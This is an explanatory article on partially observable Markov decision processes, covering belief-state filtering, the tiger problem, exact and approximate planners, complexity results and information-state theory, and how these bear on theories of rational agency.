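# Partially Observable Decision Models of Agents with Internal State, and Their Use in Theories of Rationality

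## What the model contains: hidden state, observations, actions and memory

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in a world whose state it cannot see. The agent receives observations that depend on the state, chooses actions that change the state, and collects rewards. Classic applications include deciding when to stop a machine or close a bridge for inspection. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) adds robot navigation, spoken dialogue systems, medical treatment planning and the management of invasive species.

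Theorists of rationality use the same model to argue about whether capable agents in general must have beliefs, what they must remember, and how they should choose. These arguments rely on the model's assumptions, so it helps to understand each of its parts.

### A robot in a corridor

Spaan illustrates the model with a robot in a circular corridor, which is divided into 26 cells and has three identical doors. The robot's sensor reads either "door" or "corridor" and is right nine times in ten. The robot can go forward or backward. Either command moves it four cells with probability 0.6, and three or five cells with probability 0.2 each. The robot has a map but does not know its position on it. It cannot work out its position from a single reading, because the doors look alike and the sensor makes mistakes.

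Suppose for a moment that the robot could always read off its exact cell. Its situation would then be a Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP by four items:

- S, a finite set of states (here the 26 cells);
- A, a finite set of actions (forward, backward);
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
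- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. If we know the robot's current cell, knowing how it got there doesn't improve our predictions. This assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the modeller chooses what counts as a state. If the battery level affects how far the robot rolls, the modeller can include it in the state, although this makes the set of states larger.

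In a POMDP, the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state directly. The full model is a tuple (S, A, Ω, T, O, R, γ, b₀). Ω is a finite set of observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The discount γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and b₀ is a probability distribution over the starting states. If a robot has no information about where it starts, b₀ assigns probability 1/26 to each of the 26 cells.

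The observation function can represent noise, where the same state can produce different observations. It can also represent aliasing, where the agent treats two different situations as the same because its observation or memory does not distinguish them. In the extreme case, every state yields the same observation, so the sensor provides no information about the state. An MDP is the opposite extreme, where the agent observes the state itself.

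The reward depends on the hidden state and the action, so the agent need not see it. In *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques*, Murphy (2000) gives the agent the reward as a special observation, whereas the agent of Kaelbling and colleagues tracks its position without using the reward. A reward that the agent sees can reveal the hidden state, so it should be included among the agent's observations.

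Kaelbling and colleagues point out that every action in general both changes the world and brings information, and that an optimal agent weighs the two effects together. For example, a robot that stops to read a sign loses time, and one that drives into a wall learns that it was in a dead end. The model therefore has no separate class of actions for finding things out.

Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that a POMDP treats every element of the decision process as known except the current state. This is the model's most demanding assumption. The robot may not know where it is, but it has a correct map and correct figures for wheel slip and sensor error. A modeller can relax the assumption by treating an unknown constant, such as the true error rate, as another hidden part of the state that never changes. The agent must still have a correct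 list of the values that constant might take.

### Histories, returns and policies

The agent's history at time t is the sequence of its observations and actions up to then. A policy is a rule that maps the history, or something computed from it, to a single action (a deterministic policy) or a distribution over actions (a stochastic policy). A stationary policy is the same at every time step.

To compare policies one needs a measure of success. The usual choice is the expected discounted return, the expected value of

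r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount keeps the infinite sum finite. It also has a second reading, which Kaelbling and colleagues give: the same number is the expected total of undiscounted reward if the run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9 the agent acts as though it had ten steps to live on average, however long it has already lived. That is why the best policy in a discounted MDP can be stationary. An agent with a fixed last day has reason to behave differently as the day approaches.

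In an MDP, a stationary, deterministic rule that maps states to actions is enough to achieve the optimum. When the state is hidden, a rule that instead maps the latest observation to an action can fail badly. Spaan shows this with an example taken from Singh and colleagues, in which a world has two states that look identical. Action a₁ moves the agent from the first state to the second and does nothing in the second. Action a₂ does the reverse. The agent receives a reward of r when it changes state and −r when it does not.

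With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that could see the state would move every time and collect a return of 10. A deterministic agent that can't see the state or remember its past actions must repeat one action forever. At best it succeeds once and then fails at every later step, for a return of −8. Choosing actions with a fair coin raises the expected return to 0, the best any stationary memoryless policy can do. An agent that remembers its last action and alternates gets at least 8, because it can fail only on the first step.

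So randomness helps a little, but memory helps much more. One bit of memory is enough, even though the observations contribute nothing, because each action determines which state the agent is in next. For example, after a₁ the agent is in the second state, wherever it started.

### Internal state and perfect recall

An agent could in principle keep its whole history and let its policy depend on that, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and two observations, each step can go four ways, so after ten steps there are more than a million possible histories. Murphy concludes that an agent with finite memory has to compress an unbounded history into an internal state and act on that.

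Internal state, then, is whatever the agent carries from one step to the next and acts on. Call it z. An update rule changes it,

z′ = f(z, a, o),

where a is the last action and o the new observation, and the policy picks the next action from z′. Very different systems share this form.

| System | What z is | What f does | How z fixes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with two set points | heater on or off | switches on below the lower point, off above the upper one, otherwise leaves z alone | z is the command to the heater |
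| Finite-state controller | one of a fixed, finite number of memory states | looks up the successor listed for the current memory state and the observation | each memory state has its own action |
| Recurrent neural network | a vector of numbers | computes a new vector from the old one and the input, with learned weights | further learned weights turn the vector into an action |
| Exact Bayesian agent | the belief state, a probability distribution over hidden states given the history | applies Bayes' rule, using T and O | a policy defined on distributions |
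| Complete record-keeper | the whole history | appends a and o | any rule on histories |

The thermostat has a small amount of memory, because whether the heater runs at a temperature between the two set points depends on which one the room passed last. A thermostat with one set point also fits the model, with an f that discards everything except the latest reading. Hansen's *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* represents policies as finite-state controllers. Such a controller runs without computing any probabilities about the world, but some POMDPs have no optimal policy that a finite controller can express. The exact Bayesian is the only agent in the table whose internal state cannot be defined without T and O.

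As the last row shows, any device that takes inputs and gives outputs in discrete steps fits the form, since z can be the complete record. The form does assume that time comes in steps and that the world affects the agent only through o.

An agent has perfect recall if it never loses information it once had about its own observations and actions. In terms of the update rule, this means that the current z always determines the entire past sequence of actions and observations. Only the complete record-keeper is sure to meet this condition. Even the exact Bayesian can fail it. In the two-state world, the Bayesian is certain after a₁ that it is in the second state, whatever happened earlier, so it cannot recover how it began. It has lost nothing useful, provided that its model is right and only reward matters. Nothing in the tuple requires perfect recall. Theorists assume it when they let the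 policy depend on the whole history, or on a summary that is as good as the whole history, and they can easily do this without stating the assumption.

### Where the model came from, and a version about agents

Monahan credits Shiryaev and Dynkin with the first studies of controlling a random process under incomplete information about its state, and Drake with the first explicit POMDP. Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) is also part of this early work, which treated the problem as one of stochastic control. Sondik's 1971 doctoral thesis made solutions computable, at least for small problems with finitely many states. Smallwood and Sondik published the part for a fixed number of steps in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973). For control problems with continuous quantities, Åström reported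 in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications* (1975) that nobody had yet solved a realistic problem with the general non-linear theory. He attributed this to the size of the hyperstate, his term for the probability distribution over the original states. Kaelbling and colleagues brought the operations-research work to artificial intelligence in 1998. They also presented a new exact algorithm and a now-standard picture of the agent, in which a state estimator maintains the belief state and a policy acts on it.

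The tuple of a POMDP defines the problem, and the agent's internal state is part of the solution, so the engineer can use any memory that works. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay written to compare the safety of different designs for AI systems, includes the internal state in the model. A Cartesian world model is a POMDP without the reward and the discount, but with an explicit set of internal states. It has four sets (environmental states, observations, internal states and actions) and three maps. *Observe* gives the probabilities of observations in each environmental state, *orient* gives the probabilities of the next internal state from the observation and the old internal state, and *execute* gives the effects of actions on the environment. The agent supplies a fourth map, *decide*, from internal states to actions.

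*Orient* does not take the last action as an input, unlike the rule f above. This does not matter if *decide* is deterministic, because the old internal state then determines that action. An agent that randomises would have to receive its own action as an observation to know what it did.

Leaving out the reward leaves open whether the agent's goals are about the environment or about the agent's own observations, actions or internal states, which a POMDP settles by definition. The name "Cartesian" refers to a further assumption, that there is a clean boundary between agent and environment. According to the essay, no such boundary exists in reality.

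The essay also shows that any POMDP can be converted into a Cartesian world model with an equivalent optimal agent. The internal states are all the probability distributions over hidden states, *orient* is Bayesian updating, and the utility function is the discounted reward. The reverse conversion fails under a strict matching of types, because a POMDP agent has infinitely many possible belief states, while a Cartesian world model may have only a few internal states. The essay calls this non-equivalence a technicality. It does depend on the convention that a POMDP agent acts on belief states, whereas Hansen's controllers act in POMDPs without them.

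### Four claims that rest on the model

That convention is a small example of how people often shift from one claim to another. They use the model to support at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The *descriptive* claim is that an agent can be described this way. If the description is only that the agent has an internal state, updates it and acts on it, the claim is true of a thermostat and almost impossible to refute. Specifying the internal state, or the beliefs and goals, gives the claim more content, but this can add less than it seems to. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* finds that describing a thermostat as valuing certain observations is as simple as describing it as valuing certain internal states, because in the simplest thermostat the two correspond one to one.

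The *construction* claim is that an optimal agent can be built this way, and a theorem supports it. Kaelbling and colleagues state that a correct state estimator, combined with a policy that is optimal over belief states, behaves optimally in the original POMDP. The result assumes the true model, expected discounted reward as the standard of success, and as much computation as the task requires. It shows that this design works but does not cover other designs.

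The *necessity* claim, that a competent agent must be like this inside, is much stronger. The agent that alternates between two actions is optimal from its second step on, yet it stores one bit and no probabilities, so it is a counterexample if "like this" means having an explicit distribution over hidden states. A defender can reply that the bit matches the belief state exactly, since the last action determines where the agent is. That is true in this example, but it changes the claim from one about what the agent computes to one about what an observer could infer from its memory. The construction theorem does not prove either version. Both need a selection theorem, which derives something about an agent's internal structure from how well it performs.

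The *normative* claim is that a rational agent ought to be like this. Theorems about POMDPs cannot prove this on their own, because they assume the standard by which they rank policies. The modeller defines success as the expected sum of rewards, so that definition cannot be used as evidence that rational agents maximise such a sum. A separate problem is that some agents cannot meet the norm. For example, a robot with one bit of memory cannot store a probability distribution over 26 cells. The robot is irrational if the norm applies to its design, but if the norm applies to its conduct given that design, it is rational as long as it uses the bit as well as possible. The POMDP tuple does not specify which of these the norm applies to.

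## Computing a belief state and planning with it

Kaelbling and colleagues describe an optimal agent whose state estimator takes only two lines of algebra. Its policy is much harder to find, and for problems without a time limit, no program can find the exact optimum in every case.

Their tiger problem is small enough to illustrate both parts. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It can open either door or listen. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the problem starts again. The hidden state is the tiger's position, so the belief state can be described by a single number p, the probability that the tiger is on the left.

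### The Bayes filter

The state estimator is a Bayes filter. After each action a and observation o it updates the old belief b in two steps. It first predicts where the action has taken the world:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

It then corrects the prediction using the observation:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / Pr(o | b, a)

The first line adds up the probabilities of all the ways of arriving in s′. The second line is Bayes' theorem with the prediction as the prior. It divides by the sum of O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) over all s′ so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Because T and O depend only on the latest step, earlier actions and observations affect the new belief only through b.

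In the tiger problem, listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves p at 0.5. If the agent then hears the tiger on the left, the correction step compares 0.85 × 0.5 for the left with 0.15 × 0.5 for the right, and p rises to 0.85. After a second sound from the left, the products are 0.85 × 0.85 and 0.15 × 0.15, so p is 0.7225/0.745, or about 0.97. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the two products are equal and p returns to 0.5. The belief depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other. If k more have come from the left, the odds that the tiger is on the left are (17/3)ᵏ to 1.

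The prediction step matters more when actions change the state. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a row of four cells with a goal in the third. The other three cells look identical, and one move in ten takes the agent the opposite way. An agent at either end stays put if it tries to move off the row. The agent starts with a probability of 1/3 for each of cells 1, 2 and 4, and moves east. The prediction step gives 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four cells. The agent does not see the goal, so the correction step sets the third cell's probability to zero and rescales the rest, giving 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, the agent assigns the last cell a probability of 0.736.

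The prediction step is easy to omit by accident. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), which adds a Bayes filter to agents built on language models, acknowledges that an earlier version of its algorithm omitted it. In the tiger problem, the mistake has no effect while the agent listens. After the agent opens the right-hand door at p = 0.97, however, a correct filter resets p to 0.5 because the tiger has moved. Without the prediction step, p stays at 0.97 and the agent opens the same door again, at an average loss of 45.

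The filter takes little computation for a model with a few thousand states. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, so thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion states. Murphy notes that the computation needed for an exact belief grows with the number of states.

### Why the belief state is enough

Suppose two different histories lead to the same belief b. Any given action then has the same expected reward and the same probability of producing each observation after both, because these depend only on the action and the probabilities of the current states. The filter also computes the same new belief from each observation, so the argument repeats at every later step. Any plan therefore has the same expected return after either history, and an agent that knows only b can do as well as one that remembers everything. Statisticians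 call such a summary of the history a sufficient statistic.

This turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs. The agent always knows its own belief, so the new problem has no hidden state. The actions stay the same, and the reward for action a at belief b is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). The filter gives the transitions between beliefs. For example, listening at p = 0.85 moves the belief to 0.97 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.5 with probability 0.255.

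Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the reward assigned to a belief state is the agent's true expected reward, although the agent may seem to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. This holds because the agent updates its belief using a correct model, so the belief gives the true probabilities of the states. If the model is wrong, the assigned reward may differ from the true expected reward.

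The argument also assumes that the return is a sum of rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action. If the reward for opening a door also depended on which door the agent opened first, the best action could differ between two histories with the same p. To restore the result, the modeller would have to add the first door opened to the state.

The theorem establishes that some optimal policy depends on the belief alone. Chattopadhayay and Halder make the stronger claim that any optimal policy based on histories must be expressible as a function of the belief. That is too strong, because several actions can be equally good. Suppose the agent can listen with its left ear or its right ear, at the same cost and accuracy. It could choose the ear according to how many doors it has opened so far and still act optimally, although its choice would not be a function of p.

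A cruder summary, such as the most likely state, is usually not enough. The most likely state is the same at p = 0.55 and p = 0.97, but the agent should listen at 0.55 and open the right-hand door at 0.97.

### When to open a door

With one action left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100,

and listening has a reward of −1. Opening is better only if p is above 0.9. At 0.85 it would lose 6.5 on average, and at 0.97 it would gain about 6.7.

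In this calculation listening has no benefit, and the agent chooses it on the last step only when opening either door has a lower expected reward. With more steps left, a sound can improve a later decision, and opening a door discards what the agent has learned. An agent at p = 0.97 with two steps left and no discounting expects a total reward of about 5.7 if it opens now, because it must spend its last step at p = 0.5, where the best it can do is listen. If it listens first and opens only after another sound from the left, it expects about 6.6.

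The threshold therefore depends on the horizon. Kaelbling and colleagues worked out the thresholds for finite horizons in the table below. For an infinite horizon, Hahsler and Kamalzadeh publish a solution with a discount factor of 0.75 in *pomdp*, the guide to a software package of the same name. The last threshold in the table follows from the values in that solution.

| Steps left | Discount | Agent opens the right-hand door when p is above |
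|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.90 |
| 2 or 3 | none | never (at p = 1 opening and listening tie) |
| 4 | none | about 0.93 |
| no limit | 0.75 | about 0.947 |

In Hahsler and Kamalzadeh's solution, an agent that starts at p = 0.5 listens, listens again at 0.85, and opens a door at 0.97. Its expected discounted return is 1.93. Kaelbling and colleagues also find, for their own discounted version of the problem, that the agent should listen until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. An agent can follow this rule by counting, without calculating probabilities.

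When the agent hears less accurately, the one-step threshold of 0.9 makes it act too early. Kaelbling and colleagues find that an agent that hears correctly only 65% of the time should wait for a lead of five. A lead of four already gives a belief of 0.92, but listening once more is still worth the penalty.

### Alpha-vectors and exact planning

There are infinitely many beliefs between 0 and 1, so a planner cannot work out the best action for each one separately. Sondik's 1971 thesis showed a way around this, which Kaelbling and colleagues explain with policy trees. A policy tree is a complete plan for a fixed number of steps. It gives a first action, then a second action for each possible observation, and so on.

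A policy tree has an expected return for each hidden state, and the list of these returns is its alpha-vector, α. An agent with belief b that follows the tree has an expected return of b · α = Σₛ b(s) α(s), the average of the list weighted by its belief. This is a linear function of b, so in the tiger problem its graph against p is a straight line. With one step left, there are three trees. Their vectors, with the return for a tiger on the left first, are (−1, −1) for listening, (10, −100) for opening the right-hand door and (−100, 10) for opening the left-hand door.

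At each belief the agent picks the tree with the highest value, so the value function is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, or of flat surfaces when there are more than two states. This edge is piecewise linear and convex, meaning it curves upwards towards the extremes, where the agent is nearly certain of the state.

Because the value function is convex, a free observation never lowers the expected return of an agent that has the right model and plans optimally. The beliefs that might follow the observation average to the belief before it, so convexity implies that their average value is at least the value of that earlier belief. With one step left, an agent at p = 0.5 can expect at most −1. If someone first told it where the tiger was, it would get 10, so this information is worth 11.

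In Hahsler and Kamalzadeh's solution, five vectors make up the value function for the problem without a time limit.

| Plan | Return if tiger is left | Return if tiger is right | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open left, then start again | −98.55 | 11.45 | below 0.053 |
| Listen, with the right one sound ahead | −10.85 | 6.52 | 0.053 to 0.264 |
| Listen, with neither side ahead | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.264 to 0.736 |
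| Listen, with the left one sound ahead | 6.52 | −10.85 | 0.736 to 0.947 |
| Open right, then start again | 11.45 | −98.55 | above 0.947 |

Each entry can be calculated from the others. If the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door gives a reward of 10 and returns the agent to the start, where its expected return is 1.93. With a discount factor of 0.75, the return is 10 + 0.75 × 1.93 = 11.45. If the tiger is on the left and the agent has heard one more sound from the left than from the right, listening again gives a reward of −1. The agent then opens the right-hand door with probability 0.85 or is back at the start with probability 0.15, so the return is −1 + 0.75 × (0.85 × 11.45 + 0.15 × 1.93) = 6.52.

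The difficulty is the number of possible trees. Braziunas (2003), in *POMDP solution methods*, gives this number as |A| raised to the power (|Ω|ᴴ − 1)/(|Ω| − 1) for a horizon of H steps. The tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, has 3 trees for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four.

Value iteration avoids listing them all. It works backwards from the last step and keeps only the vectors that are best at some belief. To plan for t steps, it combines each first action with every way of assigning one of the surviving (t − 1)-step vectors to each observation. This produces |A| × |V|^|Ω| candidates, where |V| is the number of surviving vectors. It then solves a linear program to test each candidate and discards those that are not the best at any belief. In the tiger problem, the three one-step vectors produce 27 two-step candidates, of which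 five remain.

The exponent in that formula is the number of observations. If the agent could hear ten different sounds instead of two, five surviving vectors and three actions would produce more than 29 million candidates in a single round. Later exact algorithms are designed to generate fewer. The witness algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues starts from a few vectors and searches for a belief, called a witness, at which they give too low a value. It adds the best vector for that belief and repeats the search until no witness remains. Incremental pruning, which Spaan describes, handles the observations one at a time and discards useless combinations before building larger ones.

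These methods save much work on some problems, but the set of useful vectors can still become very large. Murphy estimated in 2000 that exact methods could handle a few dozen states. When there is no time limit, the value function can have infinitely many linear pieces. The tiger problem is an easy case. In the run that Kaelbling and colleagues report, the structure of the solution stopped changing at a horizon of 56 steps.

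### How hard the problem is in general

Better algorithms are unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding an optimal policy is P-complete for an MDP and PSPACE-complete when the state is only partially observed. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input, and PSPACE is the class it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in their class. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

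The result applies when the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the model's description. It describes the worst case, so particular POMDPs can be easy. It also sets no limit on the length of the policy's description. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* studies policies that must have short descriptions. Finding the best such policy is complete for NP^PP, a class inside PSPACE, so the restriction makes the problem easier in theory, though it remains very hard in practice. Even calculating the expected total reward of one given small policy is complete for PP, a class of problems about whether a random process succeeds more than half the time.

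When the number of steps has no limit, no algorithm can correctly determine for every POMDP whether some policy's expected total reward reaches a given level. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) show this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* for infinite and indefinite horizons, whether or not the reward is discounted.

This result is compatible with the fact, which Kaelbling and colleagues state, that a long enough finite plan approximates the discounted optimum as closely as one likes. In the tiger problem with a discount of 0.75, for example, everything after step 50 can change the return by at most 400 × 0.75⁵⁰, or about 0.0002. If the optimum lies above or below the given level, a close enough approximation eventually shows which. If it lies exactly at the level, no approximation can establish that, and no general method recognises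 these cases.

No algorithm can always find an exactly optimal policy, so a norm that requires every agent to find one is too demanding. When future rewards are discounted, a norm that accepts a small fixed shortfall avoids this problem, although the computation may still take far too long to be useful.

### Planning for only some beliefs

A quick way to get a policy is the QMDP heuristic, which assumes that the agent will see the state from the next step on. It first solves the MDP in which the agent can always see the state, then picks the action with the highest average value over the current belief.

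In the tiger problem, an agent that could see the tiger from the next step on would get the same future reward whatever it did now. QMDP therefore compares only immediate rewards, and opens a door at the one-step threshold of 0.9 whatever the horizon. With 85% accurate hearing, an agent that starts at 0.5 behaves the same under QMDP as under the optimal policy, because its belief never falls between 0.9 and 0.947, where the two policies differ. With 65% accurate hearing, QMDP opens a door when the agent has heard the tiger four more times on one side than on the other, while the optimal policy waits for a lead of five.

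Murphy writes that heuristics of this kind never gather information. A QMDP agent does listen, but only because no available action has a smaller penalty. If it could also wait without penalty, it would choose to wait at p = 0.5 and would do so forever. The same defect matters in bridge inspection, an application Spaan takes from Ellis and colleagues (1995). Closing the bridge costs money, only an inspection provides information about its condition, and an inspection can miss a flaw. If inspecting the bridge does not itself alter it, a QMDP agent always leaves the bridge open and skips the inspection. A POMDP planner can weigh the cost of the closure against the expected damage from waiting.

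Point-based methods do take future uncertainty into account, but only for a sample of beliefs. Point-based value iteration (PBVI) works as follows.

1. Simulate the model from the initial belief and collect some of the beliefs that turn up in a set B.
2. For each belief in B and each action, compute the belief that would follow each observation, and find the existing alpha-vector with the highest value there.
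3. Combine these into the vector for "take this action, then follow those plans". Keep the vector of the best action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, and add more beliefs to B if time allows.

PBVI keeps at most one vector per belief in B after each round, which limits the number of vectors, but it does not guarantee optimality at beliefs outside B. Spaan explains that the method relies on the plans generalising well to nearby beliefs, which depends on the problem and the choice of B.

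Hahsler and Kamalzadeh solved the tiger problem with a point-based method. Their solver used 25 beliefs, namely 0.5 and the beliefs after leads of one to twelve sounds on either side. The resulting five vectors give the right values at the beliefs that an agent starting from 0.5 will meet, but can give slightly low values elsewhere. For example, if an agent starts at p = 0.945 because of a tip-off, the vectors give an expected return of 5.56. The agent can get 5.60 by listening and, if the sound comes from the right, carrying on as though the left were one sound ahead. None of the five plans contains this combination, because an agent that starts from 0.5 never needs it.

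SARSOP narrows the sample further, aiming for what Spaan describes as the beliefs that an agent reaches by following an optimal policy. That policy is unknown at first, so the algorithm approaches this set gradually. It grows a tree of beliefs from the initial one and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each. The alpha-vectors provide the lower bound, and a more optimistic calculation, such as QMDP's, can provide the upper bound. SARSOP explores the actions with the highest upper bounds, backs up the values along the path, and cuts off an action once its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound.

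In the tiger problem, an optimal agent that starts from a belief of 0.5 only ever has five different beliefs, so SARSOP can in principle ignore the other twenty that Hahsler and Kamalzadeh's solver used. The two bounds also show how far the plan can be from optimal at the starting belief. But the plan may be poor for an agent that starts from a different belief or strays from the expected path.

### Searching a tree of sampled states

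PBVI and SARSOP prepare a policy before the agent acts. An online planner instead searches for only the next action, carries it out, and searches again from the new belief. A full search considers every combination of action and observation at each step. The tiger problem has six combinations per step, which gives more than 60 million possible futures after ten steps. Murphy discusses reducing this number by sampling observations at random. The number of samples needed at each point does not grow with the number of states, but the total still grows exponentially with the depth of the search.

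Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP) uses samples for both the belief and the search. It represents the belief as a collection of possible states, called particles. In each simulation, it draws one particle, treats it as the true state, and moves down a tree of possible histories. It favors actions with high average returns so far and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. A simulator supplies the next state, observation and reward. When the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, POMCP adds it and continues with a simple default policy to estimate the remaining return. It then updates the average return of each action along the path.

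When its time runs out, the planner takes the action with the best average. It then receives a real observation and keeps only the particles whose simulated observation matched it. Suppose that 1,000 particles represent p = 0.5 in the tiger problem, so 500 have the tiger on the left and 500 have it on the right. After a sound from the left, about 425 of the first group and 75 of the second remain. After a second sound from the left, about 361 and 11 remain. The tiger is on the left in 97% of the remaining particles, which matches the correct probability, but almost two thirds of the original particles are gone. A rare observation can leave none, so implementations have to generate new ones.

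POMCP needs only a simulator, not explicit tables for T and O, so it can be used with very large state spaces. It does not compute the exact belief, and its estimates are guaranteed to converge to the optimum only as the number of simulations goes to infinity. With limited time, it can neglect a good action whose first few trials went badly.

DESPOT (Determinized Sparse Partially Observable Tree) also limits the search, by drawing a fixed number K of scenarios before each search begins. A scenario consists of a starting state sampled from the belief and a list of random numbers that determines the outcome of every later chance event. The tree contains all the agent's actions but only those observations that occur in at least one scenario. A search to depth D then has at most |A|ᴰ × K endpoints instead of (|A| × |Ω|)ᴰ. This reduction is modest with two possible observations but grows quickly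 as their number increases.

DESPOT searches this smaller tree with upper and lower bounds, much as SARSOP does. It also penalises complicated plans, since a plan with many branches may fit chance features of the K scenarios. Its main weakness is that it ignores events absent from the sample. At p = 0.85, ten scenarios will all have the tiger on the left about one time in five. The planner would then value opening the right-hand door at 10, when the true expected value is −6.5. More scenarios reduce this risk, but a small sample is most likely to miss rare events, including disasters.

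### Planners in 2025 and 2026

Much of the available software still uses these older ideas. Hahsler and Kamalzadeh's package, updated in 2025, offers several exact algorithms, including witness and incremental pruning, as well as a point-based method and SARSOP, which is the newest of these and dates from 2008.

Chattopadhayay and Halder recently applied the belief state to agents built on large language models, which they argue tend to commit to an action too early when information is ambiguous. In the tiger problem, this would mean opening a door after a single sound. They have a separate program run the Bayes filter and give the language model the resulting probabilities instead of the log of past actions and observations. They report that this improved the agent's returns, the accuracy of its stated probabilities and the consistency of its decisions, both on the tiger problem and on a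 simulated network attack. They compared the method with six alternatives, including QMDP and POMCP.

The filter in these tests had a model of the environment, and a simple counting rule already solves the tiger problem, so the results provide little evidence about large or unfamiliar environments. Chattopadhayay and Halder also prove that their agent follows a policy on belief states, and conclude that it inherits the optimality guarantees of POMDP theory. But the proof shows only that the agent's choice depends on nothing beyond its belief state. This would also be true of a language model that opened the left-hand door at every belief, so the proof does not establish that the agent chooses well.

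## Choosing a simpler memory than the belief state

An agent in the tiger problem can act optimally by counting how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other, because this count determines the belief. Some memories hold less information than the belief and still let the agent act optimally, because what they leave out never affects the reward.

Simpler memories are useful in practice because an exact belief state requires correct tables for T and O and becomes large when there are many hidden states. They also weaken the argument that optimal behaviour shows an agent has a belief state, since the agent may be able to act optimally with less.

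### Two conditions for losing nothing

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define an information state as a summary z of the history that meets two conditions for every history h and action a:

- z predicts the next reward as well as h does: E[r | h, a] = E[r | z, a];
- z predicts its own next value as well as h does: Pr(z′ | h, a) = Pr(z′ | z, a).

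An agent needs a memory that predicts both the reward and the memory's own next value. A memory that never changes predicts its own next value perfectly but usually fails to predict the reward. Conversely, if every reward before the last step is zero, any memory predicts those rewards perfectly, even one that has lost the information the agent will need at the end.

When both conditions hold, a planner can treat z as the state of an MDP and solve

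Q(z, a) = r(z, a) + γ Σ Pr(z′ | z, a) V(z′), with V(z) = maxₐ Q(z, a),

where the sum runs over the possible next values z′. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q(z, a) does as well as any agent that uses the whole history. The proof works backwards from the last step, where only the immediate reward matters and z predicts it as well as h does. Now suppose that at the next step the value of every history depends only on its z. The current z gives the right probabilities for the next z, so it also gives the right expected value for each action, and the argument moves back one step. With discounting, the result extends to problems without a time limit.

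The whole history is trivially an information state, and so is the belief state. In the talk *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, Mahajan (2025) mentions that the agent needs only the mean of its belief, a much smaller information state, when the system has linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. The spread of the belief also affects the expected cost, but it changes on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent sees or does.

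An agent can sometimes discard part of what it observes. Subramanian and colleagues describe a state with two parts that change independently, where the reward depends only on the first. Suppose a television showing random programmes stands next to the tiger's doors. The probability p that the tiger is on the left predicts the reward and the next value of p, so it is an information state, although it does not help predict the next picture. A full belief state would also have to cover every hidden variable that influences the programmes.

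Whether a memory is an information state therefore depends on the reward. If the agent earned reward for guessing the next programme, p would no longer be enough. A belief over the full hidden state would be enough, because it is sufficient for any reward that depends on the current state and action. So success at one task cannot show that an agent tracks more than that task requires. Proofs that competent agents must have a predictive memory, which a later section examines, must account for this limit.

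### When the conditions hold only roughly

Most practical memories meet the two conditions only approximately. Suppose a designer gives each memory value z and action a an estimated reward r̂(z, a) and estimated probabilities P̂(z′ | z, a), and then finds the best policy as though these estimates were exact. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, state a bound on how much return this policy loses compared with the best policy that uses the whole history:

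loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [ε + γ δ ρ(V̂)]

Here ε measures the error in predicting rewards. It is the average, over time steps, of the largest difference between r̂ and the true expected reward across all histories and actions at that step, with less weight on later steps. The term δ is the same kind of average for the error in predicting the memory's next value, measured as a distance between the true and estimated probabilities.

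V̂ is the value function the designer calculated, and ρ(V̂) measures how much it varies. For example, if the distance is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any set of memory values, then ρ(V̂) is the gap between the highest and lowest values of V̂.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the best possible return is 10. If ε and δ are both 0.01 and V̂ ranges from 0 to 10, the loss is at most 20 × (0.01 + 0.09) = 2. Most of this bound comes from δ, because an error about the next memory value affects all the rewards that follow. If both errors rise to 0.05, the bound becomes 10, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 10.

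The bound guarantees a good policy when the errors are small, but a policy can still be good when they are large. Large errors may occur only in histories that the agent never encounters, or they may not change which action is best.

### Four kinds of memory

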